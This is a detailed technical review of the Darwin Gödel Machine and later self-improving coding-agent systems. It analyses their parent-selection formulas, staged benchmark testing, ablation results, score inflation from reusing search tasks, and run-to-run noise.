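An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. The first factor in the weight is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. It equals 0.05 at a score of 20%, 0.12 at 30%, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at the midpoint of 50%. The 10 in the formula sets its steepness. The second factor multiplies the weight by 1/2 after one working child, 1/3 after two, and so on, which steers the search towards agents that have been tried less.

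In a hypothetical archive of two agents, one scores 50% and has three working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. The other scores 20% and has no working children, so its weight is 0.047. The weaker agent would be picked 0.047 / (0.125 + 0.047) of the time, or about 27%. If the formula ignored children, the weaker agent's chance would be under 9%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, the weaker one becomes the more likely choice.

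When the system selects parents, it counts only an agent's working children against it. An agent whose edits always break the child therefore keeps its full selection weight and can go on wasting iterations, though a low score would still make it an unlikely choice. The system stops selecting an agent that reaches a perfect score, but every other agent keeps some chance of being selected.

The fixed midpoint works here because scores stayed at or below 50%. It would work badly with stronger agents. The sigmoid flattens near the top, so an agent at 90% would have only 3% more weight than one at 80%. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint with the average score of the three best agents in the archive. If that average were 85%, the agent at 90% would have about 65% more weight than the one at 80%.

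### Ten tasks, then sixty, then two hundred

Fully testing every child would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues test in stages. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. Promising agents get another 50 tasks, and the strongest get 140 more, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, they use two stages, with 10 and then 50 tasks.

The early stages of evaluation take little compute but are unreliable. According to *Hyperagents*, which reuses the Polyglot procedure, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks, meaning at least five, to go on to the other 50. If those ten tasks were as hard as the rest, an agent with a true success rate of 38%, the best agent's level, would pass only about a third of the time. The cut-off makes more sense if the ten tasks are easier than average. Either way, chance strongly affects which agents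 are tested thoroughly.

The two runs did not use the same models throughout:

| Step | SWE-bench run | Polyglot run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the feature request | o1 | o1 |
| Editing the agent's code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Solving the benchmark tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini |

Zhang and colleagues used Claude on SWE-bench because its tasks are harder and Claude was better at programming in their early tests. They used o3-mini on Polyglot to get results faster and to avoid Claude's rate limits.

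In the Polyglot run, the score measures how well the scaffold works with o3-mini, but Claude edits the scaffold. This split weakens the paper's assumption that an agent with higher coding scores is also better at editing itself. A change that helps o3-mini write a short Rust program from scratch may not help Claude modify a Python agent. The assumption fits the SWE-bench run better, since one model does both jobs and both jobs involve changing an existing repository.

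### Scores after 80 iterations

Each run produced 80 agents, two at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot. The starting agent had a shell and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The table compares it with the best agent from each run.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset of up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50-task subset | 14.0% | 38.0% |
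| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

All three gains are larger than sampling error would produce. On SWE-bench, a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, half the standard error for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 50 tasks. Even if the starting agent attempted only 60 tasks, the 30-point gain is more than four standard errors from zero. The scores on the Polyglot subset are much less precise, at 7 and 19 solved tasks out of 50, so Zhang and colleagues also ran both agents on the full benchmark.

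They also ran the Polyglot experiment three times, with a mean final score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 tasks, those figures are consistent with final scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. If so, the headline result came from the lowest-scoring run, which was therefore not chosen for a high score. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, so how much it varies between runs is unknown.

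The absolute scores from these 2025 runs are out of date. Zhang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the experiments used models from late 2024 and early 2025. In the evaluation-free experiment by Ren, Rong and colleagues, a starting agent solved 60% of tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro before any self-editing. Other systems have built on the algorithm, and the survey by Ren and colleagues places the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent after it in the same line of work. The part of the 2025 runs that still matters is the comparison between the first agent and the last, which measures how much a scaffold could add to the models of that time.

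### OpenHands and Aider

For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared their best agent with OpenHands, a coding agent that in April 2025 was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Both agents used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands solved 53.0% of the whole benchmark and 51.0% of the 200 tasks from the self-editing run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0% of those 200 tasks.

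That is a gap of two tasks, far too small to show which agent is better. The self-editing system had roughly caught up with a good human design, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source agents still scored higher. Anthropic's simple two-tool agent had also reached 49% on the full benchmark with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent's 20% was therefore well below what people already knew how to get from the model, and most of the 30-point gain came from catching up to that level.

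It helps the comparison that both agents use the same model and the same tasks, unlike in many comparisons between coding agents. However, the tasks are a narrow sample. Of the 200, 153 come from Django, a Python framework for building websites, and nine of the benchmark's 12 projects do not appear. The first 10 tasks are all from Django, and the next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The final 140 add Astropy, an astronomy library, and many more Django issues. OpenHands scored slightly lower on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, so they are not unusually easy, at least for that agent. But the best agent's score on the other nine projects could be higher or lower than 50%.

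On Polyglot, the starting agent scored below the human-built coding assistant Aider, and the best agent scored well above it. Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents this as one of its main results. The company worked on the system with a lab at the University of British Columbia.

Aider is a weaker baseline than it may seem. Its developer normally allows it two attempts at each task, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one. They also say Aider had been tested against Polyglot for over a year, but its Polyglot leaderboard was new in December 2024, less than six months before their paper came out. The Darwin Gödel Machine spent its whole run improving its score on a sample of the Polyglot exercises. Its win shows that 80 rounds of automated tuning for a benchmark can beat a popular general-purpose tool on that benchmark, which is less surprising than beating a tool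 built for it.

### Two dips on the way to the best agent

The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. Descendants of each went on to outscore every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues see this as a benefit of open-ended exploration, since a system that always built on the top scorer could have abandoned both branches. Sakana AI also describes some lower-scoring ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

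The selection formula lets the search continue fairly easily through a small drop in score. Suppose a parent scores 30% and its first working child scores 25%. The parent's weight drops from 0.119 to 0.060 because it now has a child. The child has no children of its own, so its weight is 0.076, and it is more likely than its parent to make the next edit. A first child of this parent has the higher weight unless it scores more than about 7 points below the parent.

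It is less clear that either ancestor was really worse than its parent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found run-to-run variation of at least 1.5 points on 500 tasks. That corresponds to more than 4 points on 60 tasks, or about 6 points for the difference between two agents. Zhang and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 1, which makes output vary between attempts. A lower temperature would not have eliminated the variation, because repeated runs of one agent on the same tasks diverge even at temperature zero, as *DarwinX* (2026) points out.

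A dip might mark a harmful edit that later turned out useful, or a good edit with an unlucky score. If the edit was harmful, the archive helped by letting the system explore an idea before it paid off. If the score was unlucky, the archive helped by keeping a good agent despite a noisy test, and more testing would have done the same. Retesting the two ancestors and their parents could show which explanation is right. The experiments that remove the archive provide evidence on whether it helps at all, but they cannot show what caused these two dips.

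### When the search tasks are also the test tasks

The 50% score on SWE-bench comes from the same tasks that guided the search. The system used results on these tasks to choose parent agents, and o1 read the logs of failed attempts at them before proposing each new feature. The winning agent was also picked for having the highest score on them. Each of these steps can raise its score above what it would get on new tasks.

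The effect of picking the winner is the easiest to estimate. On 200 tasks, the run-to-run variation is at least 2.4 points. If the ten best agents were equally good, the highest of their ten scores would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or between 3 and 4 points. A second run of the winning agent on the same tasks would then give a score of 46% or 47%. An inflation of that size leaves most of the 30-point gain intact. It is bigger than the one-point gap to OpenHands, though, so the claim that the two agents are level is less secure than the claim that the system improved. (The people who built OpenHands could also study results on SWE-bench while they worked, so its score may not be fully held-out either.)

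Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured this kind of inflation in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using automated searches for scaffolds that solve problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One search used Meta Agent Search, another used an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve, and a third asked a model for 50 independent designs and kept the best. The 2024 problems guided each search, and in every case accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 problems. The accuracy of a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote fell by only about 5%, so harder problems in 2025 probably explain some of the drop but not all of it.

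Gideoni and colleagues then ran the winning scaffolds ten more times. Accuracy was lower than first reported, including on the 2024 problems, where a change in difficulty can't be the cause, so the winners had partly been lucky. The researchers recommend a small first test for every design and a larger one for roughly the top 20%. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents in similar stages, and its 200-task stage should make the SWE-bench winner's score depend less on luck than if the winner were chosen on 60 tasks. Some bias remains because the system chooses the winner using the same scores it reports.

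The Polyglot results allow a direct check for the bias in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The starting agent scored about the same on the 50-task subset (14.0%) as on the full benchmark (14.2%), but the best agent scored 38.0% on the subset and 30.7% on the full benchmark. A 7-point drop for the agent that the search selected, with no drop for the starting agent, is consistent with an inflated subset score.

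The 30.7% score covers all 225 exercises in the full benchmark, including 60 that were part of the search; the other 165 were new. The starting agent solved 32 exercises and the best agent solved 69. If each agent solved as many of the 50 subset tasks in this test as it had before, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 and the best agent solved 50. The success rate on those 175 exercises, nearly all new to the system, would then have doubled from about 14% to 29%, a gain of around 14 points compared with 24 on the subset.

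Selection may not have caused the whole difference. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran their successor system five times at the same settings, its best agents had a median score of 34.0% on the subset and 26.7% on the full benchmark. But their starting agent, which no search had selected, also scored lower on the full benchmark, at 8.4% compared with 14.0% on the subset. The subset may be easier for some agents. The gain over the starting agent was 20 points on the subset and about 18 on the full benchmark, so it shrank much less than in the 2025 run.

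Zhang and colleagues reported nothing similar for the SWE-bench run, such as their best agent's score on the other 300 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Later researchers have been stricter. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) also generated 80 candidates per run, but on question-answering and instruction-following benchmarks, which are much cheaper to test on. It split each benchmark into 300 items for the search, 150 for checks along the way, and about 300 that only the selected scaffolds attempted.

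## Experiments that remove the archive or the self-modification

Zhang and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's search with parts switched off to find out which ones produced its 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Without an archive, the agents barely improved. With an archive but a modifier that never changed, the final score was about 39% instead of 50%. The score was also about 39% when the system always built on the top scorer. The drop from removing the archive is far too large to be luck. The other two drops, of 10 or 11 points, are less certain because the paper reports only one SWE-bench run of each version.

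### Three reduced versions

In the latest-only version, each working child replaces its parent, even if it scores worse, and then makes the next edit. If a child can no longer edit code, the system discards it and the parent tries again.

The fixed-modifier version keeps the archive and the rule for choosing parents, but the starting agent makes every edit. It works on a copy of the chosen parent, so the agent doing the editing never changes.

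In the greedy version, agents edit themselves and the system keeps its archive, but the highest scorer is always the next parent.

The table shows the score of the best agent from each run. The last two columns refer to the SWE-bench runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
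| Latest only | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

### How far an unchanged modifier got

The fixed-modifier run gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a plain editor, a supply of feature requests, and scores to pick the parents, achieved around 60% of the improvement without self-modification. The Self-Improving Coding Agent lacked this kind of control.

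Self-modification may account for the other 10 or 11 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the run with a fixed modifier improved early and then levelled off, as one would expect if better agents also make better edits.

The difference in the share of working children is the most direct sign that the agents became better at editing agents. The fixed-modifier run's 32.5% is consistent with 26 working children out of 80, compared with 41 in the full run. That difference would be about 2.4 standard errors if the edits were independent, but they are not quite independent, since a parent with fragile code can produce several broken children in a row.

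The whole benefit of self-modification could come from one upgrade to the agent doing the modifying, rather than from improvements that compound. The starting agent has to rewrite a whole file to change one line, which gives it many chances to break something. Once an agent has a tool for replacing a short piece of text, it no longer has this problem.

A further control could test this by using a fixed modifier with a decent editor, such as Anthropic's two-tool agent. If that run also reached 50%, self-modification would mostly have repaired a weakness that the designers introduced on purpose. If it levelled off at 40%, the case for compounding would be much stronger.

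### Without an archive, bad edits stay

The run that kept only the latest agent ended 3 points above the starting agent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it had not improved on its starting score after 80 iterations. Its agents could rewrite themselves as freely as those in the full system, so self-modification alone produced little or no improvement.

Bad edits explain much of this. When a child works but performs worse, the latest-only system cannot return to the parent. The weaker agent also becomes the next modifier, so one bad edit lowers the benchmark score and makes a good next edit less likely. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation. The share of working children was also only 32.5% here, even though the modifier kept changing, perhaps because it never became very good at coding.

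However, this version lost selection by score as well as the archive of old agents. In the full system, agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. In the latest-only system, any working child replaces its parent, whatever its score. If helpful and harmful edits were equally common and equally large, such a system would not improve on average, while one that could reject the harmful edits would improve steadily. The 27-point gap therefore measures the combined value of selection and of being able to return to earlier agents, which makes it poor evidence for the value of building on weaker agents.

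How much selection matters probably also depends on the model. The evaluation-free agent of Ren, Rong and colleagues improved without benchmark scores, though it started out much stronger. When edits are usually good, there is less need for an archive to undo the bad ones.

### Two attempts at the same tool

An archive also lets the system try the same idea more than once. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the SWE-bench run, in which agents 6 and 24 both have a tool for editing part of a file.

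Agent 6 kept the old edit command and added options for changing individual lines or pieces of text. A text replacement changes every occurrence of the text, including ones the model may not have meant to change. The tool also rejects edits that change the first or last three lines of a file too much, so adding an import at the top can fail. Agent 6 scored 23.3%.

Agent 24 removed the old edit command and added one that replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once, the same rule as in Anthropic's tool. It scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from it. (The paper appears to print the two feature requests under each other's numbers, but the code makes clear which agent got which tool.)

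The 17-point gap reflects more than the difference between the two editing tools. Agent 24 modified a version that could already display a chosen range of lines, whereas agent 6's parent still had the original tool. The agents also appear to have been tested on different numbers of tasks, since their scores match 14 of 60 and 81 of 200. Still, in a latest-only system, agent 6's awkward tool would have passed to its child, and a later agent would have had to notice the problem and remove it. With an archive, the search could try again from a version without the tool.

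### Going back compared with branching from weaker agents

The greedy version separates two benefits of an archive. It can undo a bad edit, because it keeps the previous best agent, and it can try a feature several times as long as no attempt beats the parent. But it cannot build on an agent that scores below the best.

The greedy run, which could return to the best agent, recovered most of the performance that the latest-only run lost. It scored 16.7 points higher than the latest-only run on SWE-bench and 16 points higher on Polyglot. The full system scored another 10.3 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. If the full system's gains over the greedy run are real, they come from sometimes choosing a weaker parent.

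Zhang and colleagues attribute the archive's benefits to stepping stones, which fits the two dips in the winning lineage. But a greedy search can also get stuck on an agent with a lucky score. On SWE-bench, an agent gets the full 200-task test only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive. An agent with a true success rate of 30% could quite easily solve 38% of those 60 tasks. It would then miss the full test and keep its inflated score, and a greedy system would modify only that agent until one of its children scored higher.

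The full system is less likely to keep picking an agent that got a lucky score, because each working child lowers its parent's chance of being picked again. It could therefore beat the greedy version just by dividing its attempts among several agents that are about equally good, even if no weak agent ever led to an especially good one. Retesting the leading agent before each greedy choice would show how much of the gap comes from lucky scores.

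### The number of tasks behind each score

The SWE-bench scores of 50.0%, 39.0% and 23.0% fit 100, 78 and 46 solved tasks out of 200. To qualify for the 200-task test, the latest-only agent, which scored 23.0%, would have needed to solve at least 25 of the first 60 tasks, which means it solved at most 21 of the other 140. It is more likely that Zhang and colleagues ran the extra tasks separately to make the final comparison fair.

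The greedy version's 39.7% is harder to explain, since no whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200 gives that figure. It fits 79 of 199, which would mean one task dropped out of the count. It also fits 23 of 58, in which case the agent would have fallen just short of the 40% threshold, never taken the longer test, and been scored on a different set of tasks from the full system. Zhang and colleagues' public model output logs should show which count is right.

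The answer changes how convincing the greedy result is. The next table shows each gap divided by its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent.

| Version compared with the full system | SWE-bench gap | In standard errors | Polyglot gap | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 27.0 points | 5.8 | 24 points | 2.8 |
| Fixed modifier | 11.0 points | 2.2 | 10 points | 1.1 |
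| Greedy, if 199 tasks | 10.3 points | 2.1 | 8 points | 0.8 |
| Greedy, if 58 tasks | 10.3 points | 1.4 | 8 points | 0.8 |

On Polyglot, the full system's best agent solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 15 for the greedy version and 14 for the fixed-modifier version. Differences of four or five tasks are weak evidence on their own, but both reduced versions also scored lower than the full system on SWE-bench. The comparisons are somewhat more precise than they appear in the table, because the versions were tested on the same tasks.

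### One run of each version

These standard errors cover only the choice of tasks. They leave out variation between runs of the same search, which could matter more, since two runs can find different features or the same feature at different times. A run that finds a good editing tool in its fifth iteration has 75 iterations left to use it, compared with 20 if it finds the tool in its sixtieth.

Zhang and colleagues ran only the full system more than once, and only on Polyglot. It averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-modifier run scored 12.7 points below that average, and the greedy run 10.7 points below. If 2.3 points were the true run-to-run variation, luck would be unlikely to explain either gap.

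But three runs give a poor estimate of variation. By the usual formula, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. *Hyperagents* reports five Polyglot runs of the successor system, with a 95% interval of 30% to 38% for their median score. With only five runs, the usual resampling method gives an interval that stretches from the lowest score to the highest, so one complete run of a system with both an archive and self-modification apparently scored just 30%. That equals the greedy version's score and is one task better than the fixed-modifier version's.

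Neither paper reports comparable figures for SWE-bench. The 10- and 11-point gaps on that benchmark come from single runs of each version, and a second run of each could plausibly halve or double them.

### Working children and unequal spending

The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the latest-only or fixed-modifier run. The full system doesn't appear to have had more attempts, since the working-child figures are consistent with 80 in each run. Most of the extra cost seems to result from its success.

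Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs around $350. The full run had 15 more working children than either of the other two runs, which adds about $5,000. At the same rate, testing an agent on all 200 tasks costs nearly $1,200, and only strong agents are tested on that many. Zhang and colleagues also found that better agents tended to cost more to run. Together, these factors could account for most of the $12,000 difference.

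The full run, however, had more chances to find a good agent, because it tested 41 working children and the fixed-modifier run tested 26. By luck alone, the best of 41 scores would be only about one point higher than the best of 26, but the extra agents also bring additional ideas. If working children arrived at an even pace, the full run had its 26th at around iteration 50, before it found its best agent, which descends from one created at iteration 56. Some of the full run's 11-point lead therefore came from having more usable agents, not necessarily from more inventive edits.

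The comparison is less favourable to the full system on a set budget. The money for one full run would pay for two fixed-modifier runs, and the better of those two would tend to score higher than a single fixed-modifier run.

### Five runs each, outside coding

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the removals, this time with five runs of each version and held-out test tasks. They used two kinds of task other than programming benchmarks. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were tested on writing one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each run lasted 100 iterations.

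The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Latest only | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed modifier | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

If the intervals again run from the lowest score to the highest, the full system's worst run beat the best run of each reduced version on both tasks. If two versions were equally good, the chance that all five runs of a given one would beat all five runs of the other is 1 in 252, so this result is much better evidence than a comparison of single runs.

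The gap on paper decisions shows that the full system got past a formatting problem that usually stopped the reduced versions, but it does not show how well those versions would have judged papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs of each reduced version still scored zero at the end, probably because they never solved the formatting problem. The runs also trained on both tasks together, and an agent that failed the short first test on either task got zero for the rest of both. The robot scores are easier to interpret. The fixed modifier improved on the starting agent there, though by less than the full system did.

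The *Hyperagents* results apply only partly to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Hyperagents*, the agent can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 makes that decision using a fixed prompt. Freezing the modifier therefore removes more from the *Hyperagents* system. *Hyperagents* also did not include a greedy baseline, so the evidence for branching from weaker agents is still one SWE-bench run and one Polyglot run.

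### The greedy version and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Zhang and colleagues say that their greedy version replicates the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent by Robeyns and colleagues. In both, the best agent makes the next edit, but the greedy version chooses that agent by benchmark score, while Robeyns and colleagues used a utility that also includes cost and time.

This changes which agents become parents. Version 4 of the Self-Improving Coding Agent scored 38% on SWE-bench, when no earlier version had scored above 22%. A search that was greedy about SWE-bench would have built on version 4 immediately. But version 4 ranked below versions 0, 1 and 3 by the rough utilities, so one of those made the next edit. The original system therefore sometimes branched from agents that were weaker on SWE-bench, which the greedy search is meant to prevent.

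The two systems also give their modifiers different information. The Self-Improving Coding Agent can read its whole archive, so it could reuse a good idea from an abandoned branch in a later edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 receives only the code of one parent and the record of one failed task. Unless the greedy version changed this, its modifier can't use anything outside the current lineage, which makes a strict selection rule more harmful.

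The two loops also started from very different agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent began with sub-agents and an overseer and ran for 15 rounds, while the greedy version began with two plain tools and ran for 80. The greedy run is therefore a reasonable test of one selection rule inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its 39.7% does not estimate how the Self-Improving Coding Agent would have done. A direct comparison would have to start both loops from the same agent and give them the same tasks and budget.

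## Later systems that choose parents or share experience differently

Four later systems keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but use it differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants have done. The Mendel Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents let an agent learn from runs in other lineages. Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change.

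The new way of choosing parents gained only two tasks out of about 60 on each benchmark. Sharing experience across lineages looks more promising, with gains of 9 and 12 tasks on Polyglot, but those comparisons appear to use one run of each system.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, which makes sense if those agents also produce good descendants. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. A mediocre agent's descendants may end up far ahead of a high scorer whose own children never improve on it.

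They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score we can expect from the best agent in its clade once the search has used up its budget:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all agents a′ in the clade of a ]

Here U(a′) is the true success rate of agent a′, and E averages over the ways the search could go. Most of the clade doesn't exist yet when the system has to choose a parent, so it estimates CMP from the tests so far:

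estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

In this invented tree, agents A and B are children of the starting agent, and each has two children of its own.

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Own score | Clade tests passed | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 12 of 20 | 60% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
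| B | Start | 8 of 20 | 40% | 28 of 50 | 56% |
| B1 | B | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| B2 | B | 15 of 20 | 75% | 15 of 20 | 75% |

A has a higher score than B, but A's children did worse than A, while B's children improved on B. Between the two, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would pick A 73% of the time, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B.

It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. Each agent's number comes from Beta(τ(1 + passed), τ(1 + failed)), where "passed" and "failed" are its clade's totals. The draws cluster around the estimated CMP but spread widely when the clade has taken few tests, so a little-tested clade still gets chances. τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the choices become less random as the budget runs down. B would beat A about 79% of the time at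 the start of the search and 87% halfway through.

B2 has the highest estimate in the tree. It has no children, so its clade contains only B2 and its estimate is its own score. The new rule therefore differs from selection by score only for agents that already have children.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new child on at least 10 tasks straight away, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. An agent that fails its first few tasks may get no more. Strong agents therefore get more weight in the clade's average, which pulls the estimate towards the clade's best agent, as the definition of CMP requires. The system adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, reaches the number of agents. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

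Wang and colleagues also prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof covers a simplified setting in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every modification uses one unit. The machine chooses between keeping a parent and keeping its child. Each agent's CMP equals the expected final score if the machine keeps that agent, so the machine only has to keep the one with the higher CMP. The theorem gives no guarantee for the real system, which only estimates CMP from a few dozen tests.

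### How well the estimate predicts

After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's way of rating an agent predicted the best score among its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent rate an agent by its own performance. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The weighted figures give more influence to ratings based on more tests.

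| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate does best in every column, though only narrowly on SWE-bench without weights. But the two ratings weren't compared under quite the same conditions. Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself. The clade estimate therefore covers only agents with at least two children, which the search had already chosen repeatedly. Each row also appears to come from a different search tree. A cleaner test would compute both ratings for the same agents in one tree.

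The weak correlations for an agent's own score also have two possible explanations. Skill at benchmark tasks may differ from skill at producing good descendants, or the scores may be noisy. If they are noisy, pooling the tests of a whole family would help even if the two skills were identical. Wang and colleagues mention this benefit of pooling, but their correlations can't distinguish noise from a real difference in skill.

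### Two more tasks, and fewer CPU-hours

Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with the same models and a limit of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the agents and a small version solved the tasks. CPU-hours count the time a run reserves processors, including idle time.

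| System | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The comparison used the same model, tasks and number of tests for each system, except that the Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its prompts no longer fit in the model's context window. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, 34 of 60 compared with 32. Their Polyglot scores are consistent with 18 and 16 of 59 tasks. Each gap is less than half a standard error, so another run could easily reverse the order.

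The difference in CPU-hours is much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot, even though both systems ran 800 tests. Part of it comes from how the Huxley-Gödel Machine schedules its work. Each processor starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last one, whereas a system that tests agents in batches has to wait for the slowest task. This scheduling is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether descendants are a better guide than scores.

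This scheduling makes a new agent's first results look too good, because easy tasks finish sooner. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass all of their first ten tests and then do worse on later ones, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. But 800 tests shared among 55 agents average about 15 each, so many parents must have had inflated scores when the system chose them.

A longer run used 8,000 tests across all of SWE-bench Verified and started from an agent with only a shell. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent with that model on the benchmark's leaderboard. The 8-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors, although the same tasks guided the search. Wang and colleagues did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine at this scale, so the result is evidence for self-editing in general but not for this way of choosing parents.

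### Comparing runs to find a fault

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and changes what the modifier gets to read. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from the log of one failed task. That log may reflect a lasting weakness in the agent or a single unlucky attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, add two kinds of comparison, both of which use logs that the archive already holds:

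- **Same agent, different tasks.** The modifier reads logs of two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a recurring fault. The paper's name for this is reaction-norm mutation.
- **Same task, different lineages.** The modifier reads logs from two agents that attempted the same task. If one succeeded, the failing agent tries to adapt what the other did to its own code. If both failed, the modifier looks for differences in how they failed. The paper's name for this is cross-lineage hybridization.

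The system picks at random among the kinds of edit it has suitable logs for, including the old kind based on a single failure. It also gives agents extra chances to attempt tasks that others have failed, which creates more overlap between lineages.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show why comparisons could help. An agent is a list of features, each right or wrong, and it solves a task only if every feature the task needs is right. Suppose it fails a task that needs features 1 to 5, and exactly one of them is wrong. An editor that picks one of the five at random has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault. If the same fault also makes the agent fail a task that needs features 4 to 8, the fault must be in feature 4 or 5, and a random pick between those two has a 1 in 2 chance of finding it.

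Comparing failures works only if they share a cause. If they don't, what they have in common may not be a fault, and the comparison will mislead the editor. Comparing lineages has a similar weakness. Agents from two lineages usually differ in many ways, and either may have succeeded or failed by chance, so the comparison can suggest which change caused a result but can't confirm it.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the search, with a setting for how much more often comparing two logs leads to a correct fix than reading one. When they set this advantage to zero, the Mendel Gödel Machine did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The simulation therefore shows how much the search would gain from better diagnosis, but real runs are needed to test whether a language model diagnoses better from two logs than from one.

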